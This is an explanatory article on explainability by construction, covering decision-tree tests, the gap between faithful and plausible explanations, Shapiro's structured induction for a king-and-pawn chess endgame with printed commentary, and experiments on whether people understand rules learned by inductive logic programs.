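# Explainability by construction: tracing learned concepts to primitive tests and putting them into words

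## What it means to trace a concept to primitive tests

In machine learning, a program learns from examples how to sort things or predict them. A bank, for instance, can give such a program its records of past loans, and the program learns which applicants tend to repay. Training on these records produces a model, a procedure that takes in a new application and returns a decision. A model can contain millions of numbers, and even when its decision is right, a loan officer who looks among them for the reason will usually find nothing she recognises.

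Explainable AI is the field that tries to give reasons for a system's outputs. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) describes a common division of the field's methods into those that explain an existing opaque model and those that build models people can interpret by design. Explainability by construction is a strict version of interpretable design. Every category the system learns is an explicit combination of simpler checks, down to comparisons such as "is this number larger than that one?", and anyone with access to the system can read the combination off its structure.

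Psychologists have long studied how people learn such concepts. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) discusses classic experiments, including Bruner and Austin's from 1956, and operations such as AND, OR and NOT that combine to form a target concept.

### A door in two comparisons

For example, a system might receive the width and height of each rectangle in centimetres. Researchers call such inputs features. Suppose the system has learned three concepts. A rectangle is upright if its height exceeds its width, tall if its height exceeds 180 cm, and door-shaped if it is both upright and tall.

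A primitive test is a yes/no check that the system does not break down further. This system has two, "height > width" and "height > 180". A concept is any category that the system has learned and uses in its decisions, either as the final verdict or as an intermediate step. Concepts and tests are the nodes of a directed graph, with an arrow from each concept to whatever defines it. Door-shaped has arrows to upright and tall, upright has an arrow to "height > width", and tall has one to "height > 180". A node with no outgoing arrow is called a leaf, and the leaves of this graph are all primitive tests.

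The trace of a decision is the part of the graph that the system uses for one input. For example, a rectangle 90 cm wide and 200 cm high is upright because 200 is more than 90, and tall because 200 is more than 180. Since it is both upright and tall, it is door-shaped. The trace can be written in English as "The rectangle is door-shaped because its height, 200 cm, is greater than its width, 90 cm, and also greater than 180 cm." The trace may be shorter for the same rectangle on its side. If the system checks "height > width" first, that test fails, and the system can reject the rectangle without checking the 180 cm threshold. People also use "the trace of a concept" to mean the whole chain of concepts and tests that defines it.

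Most concepts take more steps to trace to primitive tests. For example, *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2022) connects "zebra" to the simpler concepts "horselike" and "striped". These connections are a valid part of a graph, but they don't include any primitive tests yet. A person or learning procedure still has to determine which pixel comparisons make something striped.

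### The two usual forms of test

Many systems arrange their tests in a decision tree, with a test at the top, a branch for each answer, further tests along the branches, and a verdict where the branching stops. The trace of a decision is the path from the top to the verdict. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, set out the two forms that the tests usually take. The simpler form compares one feature with a constant, $x_i > k$. The more general form multiplies each of the $d$ features by a number, its weight, adds up the products and a constant, and checks whether the total is above zero:

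$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i x_i + a_{d+1} > 0$$

The door system uses both kinds of test. "Tall" compares one feature with a constant. "Upright" uses a weighted sum, with weight 1 on height, weight −1 on width and a constant of 0. "Tall" also fits the general formula if height has weight 1, width has weight 0 and the constant is −180, which is why Murthy and colleagues treat the single-feature test as a special case. On a chart with width on the horizontal axis and height on the vertical axis, the boundary of "tall" is a horizontal line and the boundary of "upright" is a diagonal.

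The form of the test affects how hard the concept is to learn. A typical tree-building algorithm, as Murthy and colleagues outline it, starts with all the labelled examples, scores the available tests by how well they separate the classes, splits the examples using the best test, and repeats the procedure on each part. With $n$ examples and $d$ features, there are only $n \cdot d$ distinct single-feature splits to score, but as many as $2^d \cdot \binom{n}{d}$ weighted-sum splits. For 100 rectangles with two features, that means 200 single-feature splits and up to 19,800 weighted-sum splits. For 100 examples with ten features, it means 1,000 and up to roughly 18 quadrillion. No algorithm can score that many, so tree-building algorithms either look for a good weighted sum rather than the best one or use only single features.

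Rules that test only single features can fail on new data, as Witten, Frank and Hall show in *Data Mining* with an example similar to the door. Their learner is trained on eight blocks to tell standing blocks from lying ones. Two threshold rules fit all eight. A block is lying if its width is at least 3.5 and its height is below 7. Otherwise, it is standing if its height is at least 3.5. A new block 10 wide and 8 high is lying, but the rules classify it as standing. The comparison "height > width" classifies it correctly. Witten and colleagues note that comparisons between features generalise better to new data but are harder to learn. They suggest adding the comparison to the data as an extra yes/no feature, which works because a person has already guessed which primitive test the concept needs.

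Neural networks also compute weighted sums. A neural network is a model made of many small calculators, called units or neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. The result, called the unit's activation, goes to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network's final outputs fit the examples.

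A unit with weight 1 on height and −1 on width would have a positive total for exactly the upright rectangles. We can't count on finding such a simple unit in a trained network. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) explain in *From Neural Activations to Concepts* that a concept may belong to a single unit or to the activations of a whole layer, and that most activations are matters of degree rather than yes or no.

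### Explanations that come after training

Suppose a neural network has learned both halves of the door concept, but nobody can see this from its weights. Someone who wants to know how it decides will turn to a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. SHAP, for example, gives each feature a share of the credit for an output. Another method trains a small decision tree to imitate the network's answers. The appeal of such explanations, as Lipton (2016) writes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, is that one can interpret an opaque model after the fact without giving up any of its accuracy.

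Suppose the imitating tree learns from a sample in which no rectangle is wider than 180 cm. Every rectangle taller than 180 cm in that sample is also upright, so a tree with the single test "height > 180" reproduces all of the network's answers and has perfect fidelity, the usual measure of agreement. But the tree accepts a garage door 250 cm wide and 200 cm high, while the network rejects it. The graph of the door system contains the test "height > width" whether or not the system has ever been given a garage door. Gaps like this are part of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's case against post-hoc explanation of opaque models.

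The imitating tree lacks faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it states what the model computes, and merely plausible if it convinces people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on keeping the two apart. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst thing to give her. Lipton describes a system that could lead people to make the same mistake. One model chooses actions in a game, and a second is trained to produce the explanations that human players had given for their own play. The second model's explanations can sound sensible even when the first model selected its moves on a quite different basis.

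Two programs can give the same output on every possible input without using the same concepts. A program that performs the single comparison "height > the larger of width and 180" agrees with the door system on every rectangle, but it has no node for "upright" that an engineer could correct. Jacovi and Goldberg report that much work on faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two door programs are a counterexample. Evidence from inside a network can also mislead. Researchers often train a second classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept in a layer's activations, but Lee and colleagues relay a warning that the probe may detect only a correlation. For example, a probe might recover from the activations whether a rectangle is more than a metre wide, even though none of the network's decisions depends on it.

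Jacovi and Goldberg think "inherently interpretable" is a claim that must be verified with the same checks as any post-hoc method. Their cautionary example is attention, a mechanism in language-processing networks that gives each input word a weight. Some researchers took these weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that. Bhan and colleagues point to a similar problem in concept bottleneck models, which are designed to predict named concepts first and then predict the answer from those concepts. The concept scores can leak information that the concept names don't cover to the final step.

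Comprehensibility is a separate property. An explanation is comprehensible if people can use it correctly, and only a test with people can show that. In one such test, which Jacovi and Goldberg call forward simulation, participants predict the model's decision from the input and the explanation, without access to the model. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a similar survey, with multiple-choice questions on what a formula would output and how its behaviour changes as one variable moves through an interval, scored by the rate of correct answers.

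But an explanation can help users perform well without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the content-word highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

### Four questions for any trace

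The door example is faithful and easy to follow because it is tiny. For a larger system, four things need checking:

1. Is the trace faithful?
2. Is it short enough to follow?
3. Do its primitive tests mean something to a person?
4. Do the words match the trace?

A system can pass any three of these and fail the fourth, and small changes to the door system are enough to show it.

The first question is whether an explanation is faithful to how the program decides. Suppose the program contains a leftover shortcut that accepts anything between 80 and 100 cm wide before the graph is used, but still prints the graph as its explanation. For the 90 by 200 rectangle, the printed sentence is short, its tests make sense, and its words match the printed trace, but it is false because the shortcut made the decision. Reducing the height to 100 cm reveals the error, which a more careful reading would not,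 because the program still accepts a rectangle that the printed graph would reject. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires more generally that a check be able to refute the explanation. It cites earlier work on methods whose explanations stay the same even after someone replaces the model's weights with random numbers, which means those explanations cannot be about the model.

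The shortcut also shows why Jacovi and Goldberg want to grade faithfulness instead of declaring it present or absent, since the printed graph is right about every rectangle outside the 80 to 100 cm band. That band is easy to map because there are only two features, but nobody can directly observe a language model's decision process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says researchers rely on indirect measures whose results can vary across tasks and models.

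A definition in primitive tests can also be too long to understand. Suppose the system can use only single-feature tests, and all measurements are whole centimetres up to 300. The diagonal boundary of "upright" then becomes a staircase, with a separate width limit for each height from 181 to 300. A tree that represents this exactly can use 240 tests: one for the 180 cm threshold, 119 to identify which of the 120 heights the rectangle has, and 120 on width. Each test is plain and the tree is faithful, but an accurate description of it would be tedious, and few readers would see that it amounts to "higher than it is wide, and higher than 180 cm".

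But a well-balanced version of that tree takes any one rectangle through at most nine tests. Lipton points out this difference between the size of a tree and the length of a path through it, so it makes sense to consider length both for a single decision and for the whole concept. He concludes that neither decision trees nor rule lists are inherently interpretable. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) agrees that people can't work out a decision in their heads from a very large number of simple rules, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes a comparison of models that limits the depth of its standard trees so that people can follow them. Counting tests can also make a system look simpler than it is. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that a tree of weighted sums may have fewer leaves than a single-feature tree and still contain more information,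 because each test is more complex.

The third question is what the tests are about. Suppose an earlier step replaces height and width with two mixtures, u = 0.6 × height + 0.8 × width and v = 0.8 × height − 0.6 × width, and the system sees only u and v. These preserve all the information in height and width, and the door concept still takes two tests: "7v > u" is equivalent to "height > width", and "0.6u + 0.8v > 180" is equivalent to "height > 180". For the 90 by 200 rectangle, u is 192 and v is 106, and both tests succeed. The trace is faithful and short, and a sentence about u and v can report it accurately, but that sentence would mean nothing to someone measuring height and width. Lipton's example of a meaningful test is "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and he observes that heavily engineered or anonymous features rule out such descriptions.

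A faithful trace can still be put into misleading words. Suppose the system prints "This is a door" for the 90 by 200 rectangle. The trace is faithful, has two steps and uses ordinary measurements, but it contains nothing about hinges or about leading anywhere, and a mattress on its end would pass. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell revives a term for such misleading names, "wishful mnemonic", which the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined in 1976. McDermott complained of researchers who named a piece of program UNDERSTAND and then believed the name. He advised them to call it G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Renaming "door-shaped" to G0034 leaves the two comparisons unchanged, and they still support the sentence about 200, 90 and 180 cm but not "This is a door".

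The wording can also be wrong when every name is correct. Lipton retells the case of a model that estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. "The model lowers its estimate if the patient has asthma" describes such a model accurately, but "asthma protects against pneumonia" does not. A hospital that acted on the second statement would withhold the treatment that had kept those patients alive.

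## Chess endgame rules that comment on themselves

The door concepts came with the example, so nobody had to learn them. In his University of Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, Shapiro (1983) wanted a computer to learn such concepts from examples and still be able to explain them. An expert system is a program that makes a specialist's decisions and gives reasons when asked. People usually built one by interviewing the specialist and writing down rules, and Shapiro considered one working rule per day adequate progress. Experts can rarely describe how they reach their decisions, but they are much better at giving examples, as they would to an apprentice.

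### How ID3 grows a tree

Shapiro's learning program was ID3, which Ross Quinlan published in 1979. It grows a decision tree, choosing at each split the test that most reduces uncertainty about the class. Shapiro illustrates it with the decision whether to use an umbrella, based on three features: the weather (wet, dry or blustery), whether you are sheltered, and whether you are already soaked. The correct decision is to use the umbrella only if it is wet and you are neither sheltered nor soaked.

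The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a share $p$ of the examples belongs to one class and the rest to another, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy is 0 if all the examples have the same class and 1 if they divide evenly between two classes. The umbrella problem has 12 combinations of features, and only one calls for an umbrella, so the entropy starts at 0.41 bits. Testing the weather settles the eight dry or blustery combinations. The four wet ones still have an entropy of 0.81, but they are a third of the total, so the average entropy falls to 0.27. Testing first for shelter or for soaking would leave 0.33, so the weather goes at the top of the tree. On the wet branch the other two tests tie, and the program chooses the shelter test because it comes first in the user's list.

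Shapiro's English version follows the tree branch by branch. It begins, "Test the weather. If it is blustery or dry then don't use your umbrella", and goes through shelter and soaking the same way.

When the set of examples is large, ID3 grows its first tree from a small sample. It checks this tree against all the other examples, adds some of the ones the tree gets wrong to the sample, and grows a new tree, repeating this until there are no more errors. A clash, in Shapiro's term, is a pair of examples with identical features but different classes. No tree can separate the two, so either one of the examples is wrong or the features leave out something that matters.

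### Splitting one opaque tree into nine

Shapiro's main problem was a chess endgame in which White has a king and a pawn, Black has a king and a rook, and it is White's turn. The pawn is on a7, one step from a8, where it can become a queen. The program has to determine whether White can force a win from a given position, which is possible in 129,825 of the 209,718 legal positions. None of the chess books Shapiro consulted covered this endgame.

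Given suitable features and a database of outcomes, ID3 can solve the whole problem with a single tree. Shapiro grew 50 such trees, all completely correct, but he judged them far harder to understand than his own solution. In *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, Gaines quotes Donald Michie, the Edinburgh researcher whose project Shapiro worked on, as saying that experts found "just a total blackout" in another correct ID3 tree for a chess endgame.

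Size alone can't explain why Shapiro's single trees were hard to read. They had 96 nodes on average, counting both tests and verdicts, while the solution he considered readable has 108. He blames ID3's statistical method of choosing training examples. Few of the examples meant anything to an expert, and the resulting tree was just as arbitrary.

His answer was structured induction. A chess expert first lists the features that matter most for the decision. If a programmer can code a feature directly, it becomes a primitive test. If not, it becomes a subproblem with its own list of features, and the expert keeps dividing until the programmer can code everything on the lists. ID3 then works from the bottom up, growing a tree for each of the lowest subproblems. Each finished tree gets a name and serves as a single test in the tree above it.

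Shapiro limited each tree to seven tests and tried to keep the code for each primitive test to one screenful. The trees also came out in a simple shape he calls linear, where at almost every test one answer gives a verdict and the other leads to the next test.

For the pawn on a7, the division starts from the observation that White can fail to win only if something delays the promotion of the pawn and Black can exploit the delay. One common delay is a skewer, in which the rook attacks the king and then captures the new queen behind it when the king moves away. The full solution has nine trees:

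| Tree | What it decides | Used in | Positions reaching it | Positions where the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pa7 | Is the position won for White? | top level | 209,718 | 129,825 |
| dq | Is there a simple delay to promotion? | pa7 | 188,327 | 43,663 |
| ds | Does Black threaten a delayed skewer? | pa7 | 108,535 | 101 |
| thrmt | Does a threat of checkmate cause a delay? | dq | 188,327 | 821 |
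| wka8d | Does the white king cause a delay by standing on a8? | dq | 187,506 | 3,152 |
| wkchk | Does a check to the white king cause a delay? | dq | 184,354 | 32,698 |
| dblat | Does a double attack cause a delay? | dq | 151,656 | 6,962 |
| okskr | Can Black exploit a possible skewer? | dblat | 6,584 | 6,094 |
| btoqs | Can Black soon attack the promotion square? | wkchk | 30,714 | 27,677 |

The top tree first tests whether White can safely capture the rook. If so, White wins, which settles 21,391 positions. The remaining tests check for a simple delay, black control of a8, stalemate and a delayed skewer. If any of these is present, the position is not won; otherwise White wins.

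### How the program prints its commentary

Michie proposed that the rules should produce a commentary as they run. Shapiro stored a question in English for every test and subproblem, and an answer for every point where its code could finish. When a test starts, the program prints the question, indented by its depth in the hierarchy. When the test finishes, the same instruction that returns the result also prints the answer. The commentary therefore covers exactly the tests that ran, in the order they ran.

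In Shapiro's worked position, the white king is on g8, the black king on c7 and the black rook on d4. If White's pawn promotes on a8, the rook moves to d8 and attacks the white king and the new queen at once. The black king guards d8, so the best White can do is give up the queen for the rook. That leaves only the two kings, which is a draw.

The program reaches its answer more slowly. It prints the question of whether the position is won for White, but it can't print the answer until it has finished all the tests below that question. It finds that White can't safely capture the rook, that Black doesn't control a8, that there is no stalemate, and, after two smaller tests, that there is no delayed skewer. It then tests for simple delays. The rook can't give checkmate from any square, and the white king is neither on a8 nor in check, so the first three kinds of delay don't apply.

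That leaves the double attack, which takes four tests. The first three show that the white king is on an edge of the board but not on a8, that the black king is not in the rook's way, and that the new queen would not attack the black king. The last test, katri, determines which king, if either, controls the rook's target square. Its code represents the board as grids of ones and zeros, marks the squares each king controls, and checks which of the two grids includes the target square. Only the black king's does, so it prints "YES the BK does". The results are then passed back up through the levels. There is a double attack, so there is a delay, and the position is therefore not won.

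The printout contains 19 questions, and the answer to the first one is on the last line. The printout's length depends partly on the order of the tests. Shapiro's final tree checks for simple delays right after the possible capture of the rook. In that order, the same position would need only 14 questions.

Shapiro also shows two versions that another program could produce from this text. The first puts evidence before conclusions. Every subproblem becomes an inference of the form "seeing that ... it follows that ...", and the result about White comes at the end. The second, which the computer scientist Ivan Bratko suggested, also drops the tests that made no difference to the outcome. Only the four findings about the double attack remain, followed by three conclusions: Black has a double attack, it delays the pawn, and White doesn't win.

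The shorter text is much easier to read, but it can't replace the trace. For example, it omits the finding that White can't safely capture the rook. If White could, the tree would classify the position as won. The four findings are a general rule only if White can never safely capture the rook when all four hold. Shapiro says the short version is no use for finding errors because it hides the other tests.

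### Accuracy and cost

Shapiro and two students at the University of Illinois, Rob Gordon and Marcel Schoppers, made the first division of the endgame into subproblems. None of them was a strong player, and they had no database of outcomes for this endgame. After four person-weeks and 101 examples, their trees were wrong on 1,918 positions, or 0.9 per cent. Danny Kopec, a US National Master and former Scottish champion, then supplied 263 positions, some of them duplicates, to try to find cases that the rules got wrong. This stage took another six person-weeks and reduced the errors to 15.

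Shapiro could count the errors only later, when he had a database of every position to compare the rules with. He found 15, and because the commentary showed which test had gone wrong, he corrected them all in about two hours. Errors of similar subtlety had previously taken about twenty times as long to correct. The comparison also exposed a mistake in the database, which had listed a stalemate as a win for White.

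He compared the structured trees with single trees that used the same primitive tests, both for the pawn on a7 and for an easier endgame in which White has a king and pawn and Black has only a king.

| | Structured | Single tree |
|---|---|---|
| King and pawn against king: examples needed | 60 | 304 |
| King and pawn against king: average time per position | 19.1 ms | 23.9 ms (best 13.9, worst 32.9) |
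| Pawn on a7 against rook: examples needed | 61 | 175 |
| Pawn on a7 against rook: nodes | 108 | 96 on average |
| Pawn on a7 against rook: memory × time per position | 0.135 kilobyte-seconds | 0.114 kilobyte-seconds |

All the trees in this table classify every position correctly. In the harder endgame, the single trees take about 15 per cent less computation to run, but Shapiro thought the structured trees' extra computation was a small sacrifice for rules that people could understand. Good single trees also took a lot of computation to find. In the easier endgame, growing one single tree took 140 seconds of processor time, against 2.6 seconds for all the structured trees together, and only 36 of the 128 single trees he grew took less computation to run than the structured solution.

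### Did people understand the rules?

Shapiro wanted his rules to be "brain-compatible", meaning that a person could understand them and check them mentally on any position. His evidence that they are is thin, because it comes from one reader, Kopec, who looked at one position and had helped to develop the rules. Kopec compared the three versions of the commentary on the g8 position and preferred the shortest, then the reordered text, then the raw printout. He thought the shortest would be fully adequate for an expert user.

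Shapiro also grades the results of his different methods. He rates structured rules from an expert's examples "excellent", structured rules from a database "good" and single trees from a database "poor", but he doesn't describe any test behind these grades. He reports that he knew nothing about this endgame at the start and could later discuss it with Kopec as an equal. This is some evidence that building the rules teaches the subject. Finding out whether reading them does too would require testing people who hadn't built them, as researchers later did with learned logic programs.

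Gordon and Schoppers preferred structured trees because they found them easier to understand, but they wrote in their project report that they knew of no evidence that people can't understand more general trees.

The database's lower grade suggests that a hierarchy alone is not enough. In the easier endgame, Shapiro's team often altered a primitive test just to fix one failure, and he found that these tests became "cumbersome and internally opaque". In the harder endgame there was no database to consult, so the expert would have to say what was wrong when a test failed. Every test therefore had to stay close to what the expert meant by it.

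### What came from the expert

Shapiro's commentary accurately reports the order of the tests and their results, but people wrote all the words. ID3 didn't discover the double attack or name it. The program also doesn't check the stored sentences against the code, so if someone had typed the wrong sentence for a result, the program would still have classified correctly while printing a false explanation.

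One of the tests for a white king on a8 is described as "Does a very simple pattern apply". Its code recognises a stalemate, a delayed skewer and a perpetual check, which a chess player would want to tell apart. The test decides 34 positions, and in those cases a reader would learn almost nothing from the printed question.

The trace also stops early, at primitive tests that average about fifteen statements of code, with the longest containing 41. When the code for btoqs grew to 55 lines, Shapiro drew boxes around its parts, named them and had ID3 arrange them in a tree. This turned btoqs from a primitive test into a learned concept. The end point of a trace therefore depended on how much code a programmer was willing to leave in one piece.

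The division into subproblems was partly a matter of taste. Shapiro thought the delayed skewer probably belonged with the other delays, but Kopec preferred it at the top level, so it went there. Either arrangement could give correct verdicts, though the commentaries would group the reasons differently.

Sometimes the rules classify a position correctly but for the wrong reason. The experts had included a test for checkmate, but ID3 dropped it because other tests already gave the right result in every such case. When the white king is on a8, the black king on c7 and the black rook on h8, White is checkmated. The rules correctly classify this position as not won, but on the grounds that the king's position on a8 delays the pawn. A commentary that gives this reason would accurately describe the program but puzzle any chess player. Shapiro saw the problem and proposed letting experts impose conditions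 on the tree, such as requiring it to include the checkmate test.

Shapiro also tried to measure how much the expert's structure contributed. He took the 61 examples that were enough for the structured solution and used them to train 66 single trees, with the same primitive tests but no subproblems. On average these trees got 72 per cent of positions right, compared with 62 per cent for calling every position won. They removed only 0.151 of the original 0.959 bits of uncertainty (entropy) about a position. Shapiro credits the other 0.808 bits, or 84 per cent, to the expert's structure. He adds that this figure may be too high, because ID3 might cope less well with many features at once.

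ID3's share of the work was sometimes small. Robert Reinke and Daniel Fraisl, two more Illinois students, used the method on related endgames, and Shapiro reprints their report. They could often tell what a tree should look like before running ID3, and in those cases they used it mainly to find faults in their primitive tests.

### Attempts to do without the expert's structure

Gaines argues that the trouble with single trees lies in the tree format, and he instead uses a graph of defaults and exceptions. Each path may begin with a general conclusion, which a more specific condition further along can replace. The top of Shapiro's solution then becomes a short statement: White wins unless the rook is safe from capture and at least one of four conditions holds, namely a simple delay, black control of a8, stalemate or a delayed skewer.

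Gaines first rebuilt Shapiro's nine trees in this form. He then gave his learning program the 3,196 distinct combinations of test results that occur in the endgame, without dividing the problem into subproblems. The resulting graph was correct and about as simple as the one based on the expert's structure. It also reproduced most of the expert's definition of a delayed skewer, with the sensible added condition that the white king must not be in check.

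This weakens Shapiro's case that readable rules need an expert's hierarchy. But Gaines judged the readability himself, and he says chess experts would still have to examine the part of the graph that handles rare exceptions. His program also started from the primitive tests that Shapiro's experts had defined, and used all but three of them. In the new graph, the "delayed skewer" is an unnamed group of conditions that someone who already knows the term can recognise.

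Michie also wanted to automate the invention of such concepts. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) notes that human experts were still supplying both the intermediate concepts and the primitive tests in every expert system, which does not help with a problem too complex for any expert to master. For one such problem, the endgame of two bishops against a queen, Michie and Hayes-Michie asked thirteen grandmasters to divide a long winning line into phases. Only three answered, and all three asked for their comments to stay private.

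They claim that two programs by Stephen Muggleton, DUCE and CIGOL, were the first fully successful methods for finding the structure automatically. Muggleton had already tried DUCE on Shapiro's endgame. According to Gaines, it produced a correct solution with 13 subproblems in much less time than Shapiro had needed, but it worked under manual control and Muggleton didn't publish the solution in detail.

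## Invented concepts in logic programs, and whether people understand them

Shapiro's structured induction relied on an expert to choose the intermediate concepts. Some programs in a field called inductive logic programming can create them without an expert. Such a program receives background knowledge, meaning facts and relations it may use, along with positive and negative examples of the concept it has to learn. It then searches for a set of logical rules. If $B$ is the background knowledge and $H$ the rules, the two together must imply every positive example $e^+$ and no negative example $e^-$:

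$$B \cup H \models e^+ \qquad\qquad B \cup H \not\models e^-$$

The rules form a logic program, which a computer can run and a person can read as a list of statements about the subject.

### A relation without a name

For example, suppose a learner is given only the relations "mother" and "father" and has to learn a relation p. One positive example is the pair John and Harry, where John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother. A person would soon see that p means "grandparent". The learner needs four rules to define it: father of a father, father of a mother, and so on. If it also had the relation "parent", one rule would be enough.

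In predicate invention, the learner adds a relation of its own. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, give a version of the grandparent program with an invented relation, p1. In English, its three rules are:

- p holds between X and Y if p1 holds between X and some Z, and also between that Z and Y.
- p1 holds between X and Y if X is Y's father.
- p1 holds between X and Y if X is Y's mother.

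Their learner, Metagol, works from templates. One template might be "P holds between X and Y if Q holds between X and some Z, and R holds between that Z and Y". Metagol looks for relations to substitute for P, Q and R. It can also use a new name, such as p1, but then it has to find rules that define p1.

The trace for John and Harry is exact. The relation p holds between them because p1 holds between John and Mary and between Mary and Harry. The first holds because John is Mary's father, and the second because Mary is Harry's mother. The primitive tests are lookups in the list of family facts. The trace is short and everyone understands its tests, but p1 has no descriptive name in the program. The right name is "parent", and readers can confirm this from the two rules for p1, but only because they already have that concept.

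An invented relation doesn't always shorten a program. It reduces "great-grandparent" from eight rules to three, but increases "grandfather" from two rules to three and leaves "ancestor" at four.

### Testing whether people can use the rules

Muggleton and colleagues summarise three criteria for machine learning that Michie proposed in 1988. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, as in the grandparent program. An ultra-strong learner also teaches its result to people, who then perform better than they would after studying the training data alone.

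Muggleton and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to apply the ultra-strong criterion. They modelled their measure on schoolchildren's reading tests. They defined a program's comprehensibility for a group of people as the group's average accuracy in using it to classify new cases, after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. Their first experiment was more lenient, because students saw the program again on the page with the first question.

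The 2016 experiment tested cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had all taken a course in Prolog, the programming language of these rules. The analysis covers 78 students. Each worked through four programs, which defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, in that order, and answered seven questions about each. Every program called its target relation p. Some students saw the words "mother" and "father", while others saw q1 and q2 and a family tree with meaningless names. Each student had p1 in two of the four programs. Students also had to say what p meant, and what p1 meant if the program included it, either before or after the seven questions.

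Familiar names such as "mother" and "father" helped, but including p1 generally didn't. The only hint that p1 helped was for great-grandparent, when students had only meaningless names and didn't have to think of a name until after the questions. Students with p1 scored about 1.6 points higher out of seven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Great-grandparent is also the program that p1 shortens most.

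Students who correctly named the target relation answered more questions correctly. The table gives average scores out of seven, with the number of students in brackets:

| Relation | Correct name | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

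Finding the word may help people use the rule, but Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that being able to work out the answers may instead make the relation easier to recognise. In a pilot study, some students had named the relations unprompted before answering. The main experiment therefore tested whether asking for a name first would raise scores, and it didn't. The table concerns names for p, so it can't show whether recognising p1 as "parent" made a difference.

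Wrong names were often close to the right one. Some students called the grandparent relation "grandfather", which is too narrow, and some called the ancestor relation "related", which is too broad. Either name would be a misleading label for a correct program.

The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a rule in an invented branch of chemistry and tested 43 students. At first, 22 of them saw only examples and tried to find the rule themselves. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and one was right. The 21 who failed to find the rule averaged 1.76 out of seven on a test. After seeing Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on a similar test.

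Practice could explain some of that improvement, but the remaining 21 students, who did an unrelated task and then saw the rules immediately, scored 4.33 on their first attempt. This is good evidence that the rules helped, at least for students who could read Prolog, but little evidence about whether people understand invented concepts. Metagol's definition had four rules, the number needed to define grandparent without p1, so the students probably didn't have to understand an invented relation.

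### When a correct explanation made people worse

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues asked whether correct rules could also do harm. They first tried to teach noughts and crosses, but the explanations had no consistent effect. Most adults already knew the game, and the middle-school pupils seemed overwhelmed by the information.

They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game. The board has three islands with three territories each, and every territory is marked with one or more resources. A player wins by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The possible moves and winning combinations are the same as in the original game, but few players would notice.

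The learner, MIPlain, starts with three primitives: making a move, recognising a won board, and counting pairs. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. MIPlain learned these strategies:

- To win in one move, make a move that wins.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. The opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that after your opponent's reply you have no pairs but can win in two.

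The main comparison involved 58 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who all had middling scores on a first test. Half practised on nine choices and saw the correct answers. The other half also saw explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers had translated from MIPlain's rules. Everyone then took a second test.

The explanations helped with positions that could be won in two moves (p = 0.028) but made no difference with those that could be won in one. With positions that needed three moves, people who had received explanations did worse than before (p = 0.005), even though the explanations were correct.

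Being able to use a rule also turned out to be different from being able to state it. Other Mechanical Turk participants described their strategies in writing. For wins in two, 2 of 37 descriptions from people who had seen explanations met the researchers' standard for a good answer, compared with 1 of 33 from people who hadn't. Nobody gave a good description of a win in three.

Ai and colleagues propose two limits on when an explanation can help, which together they call a cognitive window. One limit is on how many possible programs a person can search through while learning. If a group can understand at most $n$ rules, the limit is

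$$m^n \, p^{(1+j)n}$$

where $m$ is the number of templates, $p$ the number of relations available and $j$ the largest number of conditions in a rule. The Island Game has four templates, two relations (moving and counting pairs) and up to two conditions per rule. From the written answers, they estimated that the Mechanical Turk group could manage two rules, which gives 1,024 possible programs. A strategy for winning in three takes seven rules when written out in full, and the same formula then gives about 34 billion. They predict that an explanation over the limit will do harm.

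The other limit concerns the work of applying a rule. They estimate this by adding up the symbols a computer would process while running it. For example, finding one legal move on a nine-square board takes 34 symbols: 12 for the question, 21 for the answer and 1 for success. An explanation shouldn't help if applying it takes as much work as a solution that uses only the rules of the game. For wins in one move, the two are identical. For wins in two moves, an earlier learner without pairs had to check every reply by the opponent, and counting pairs avoids that work.

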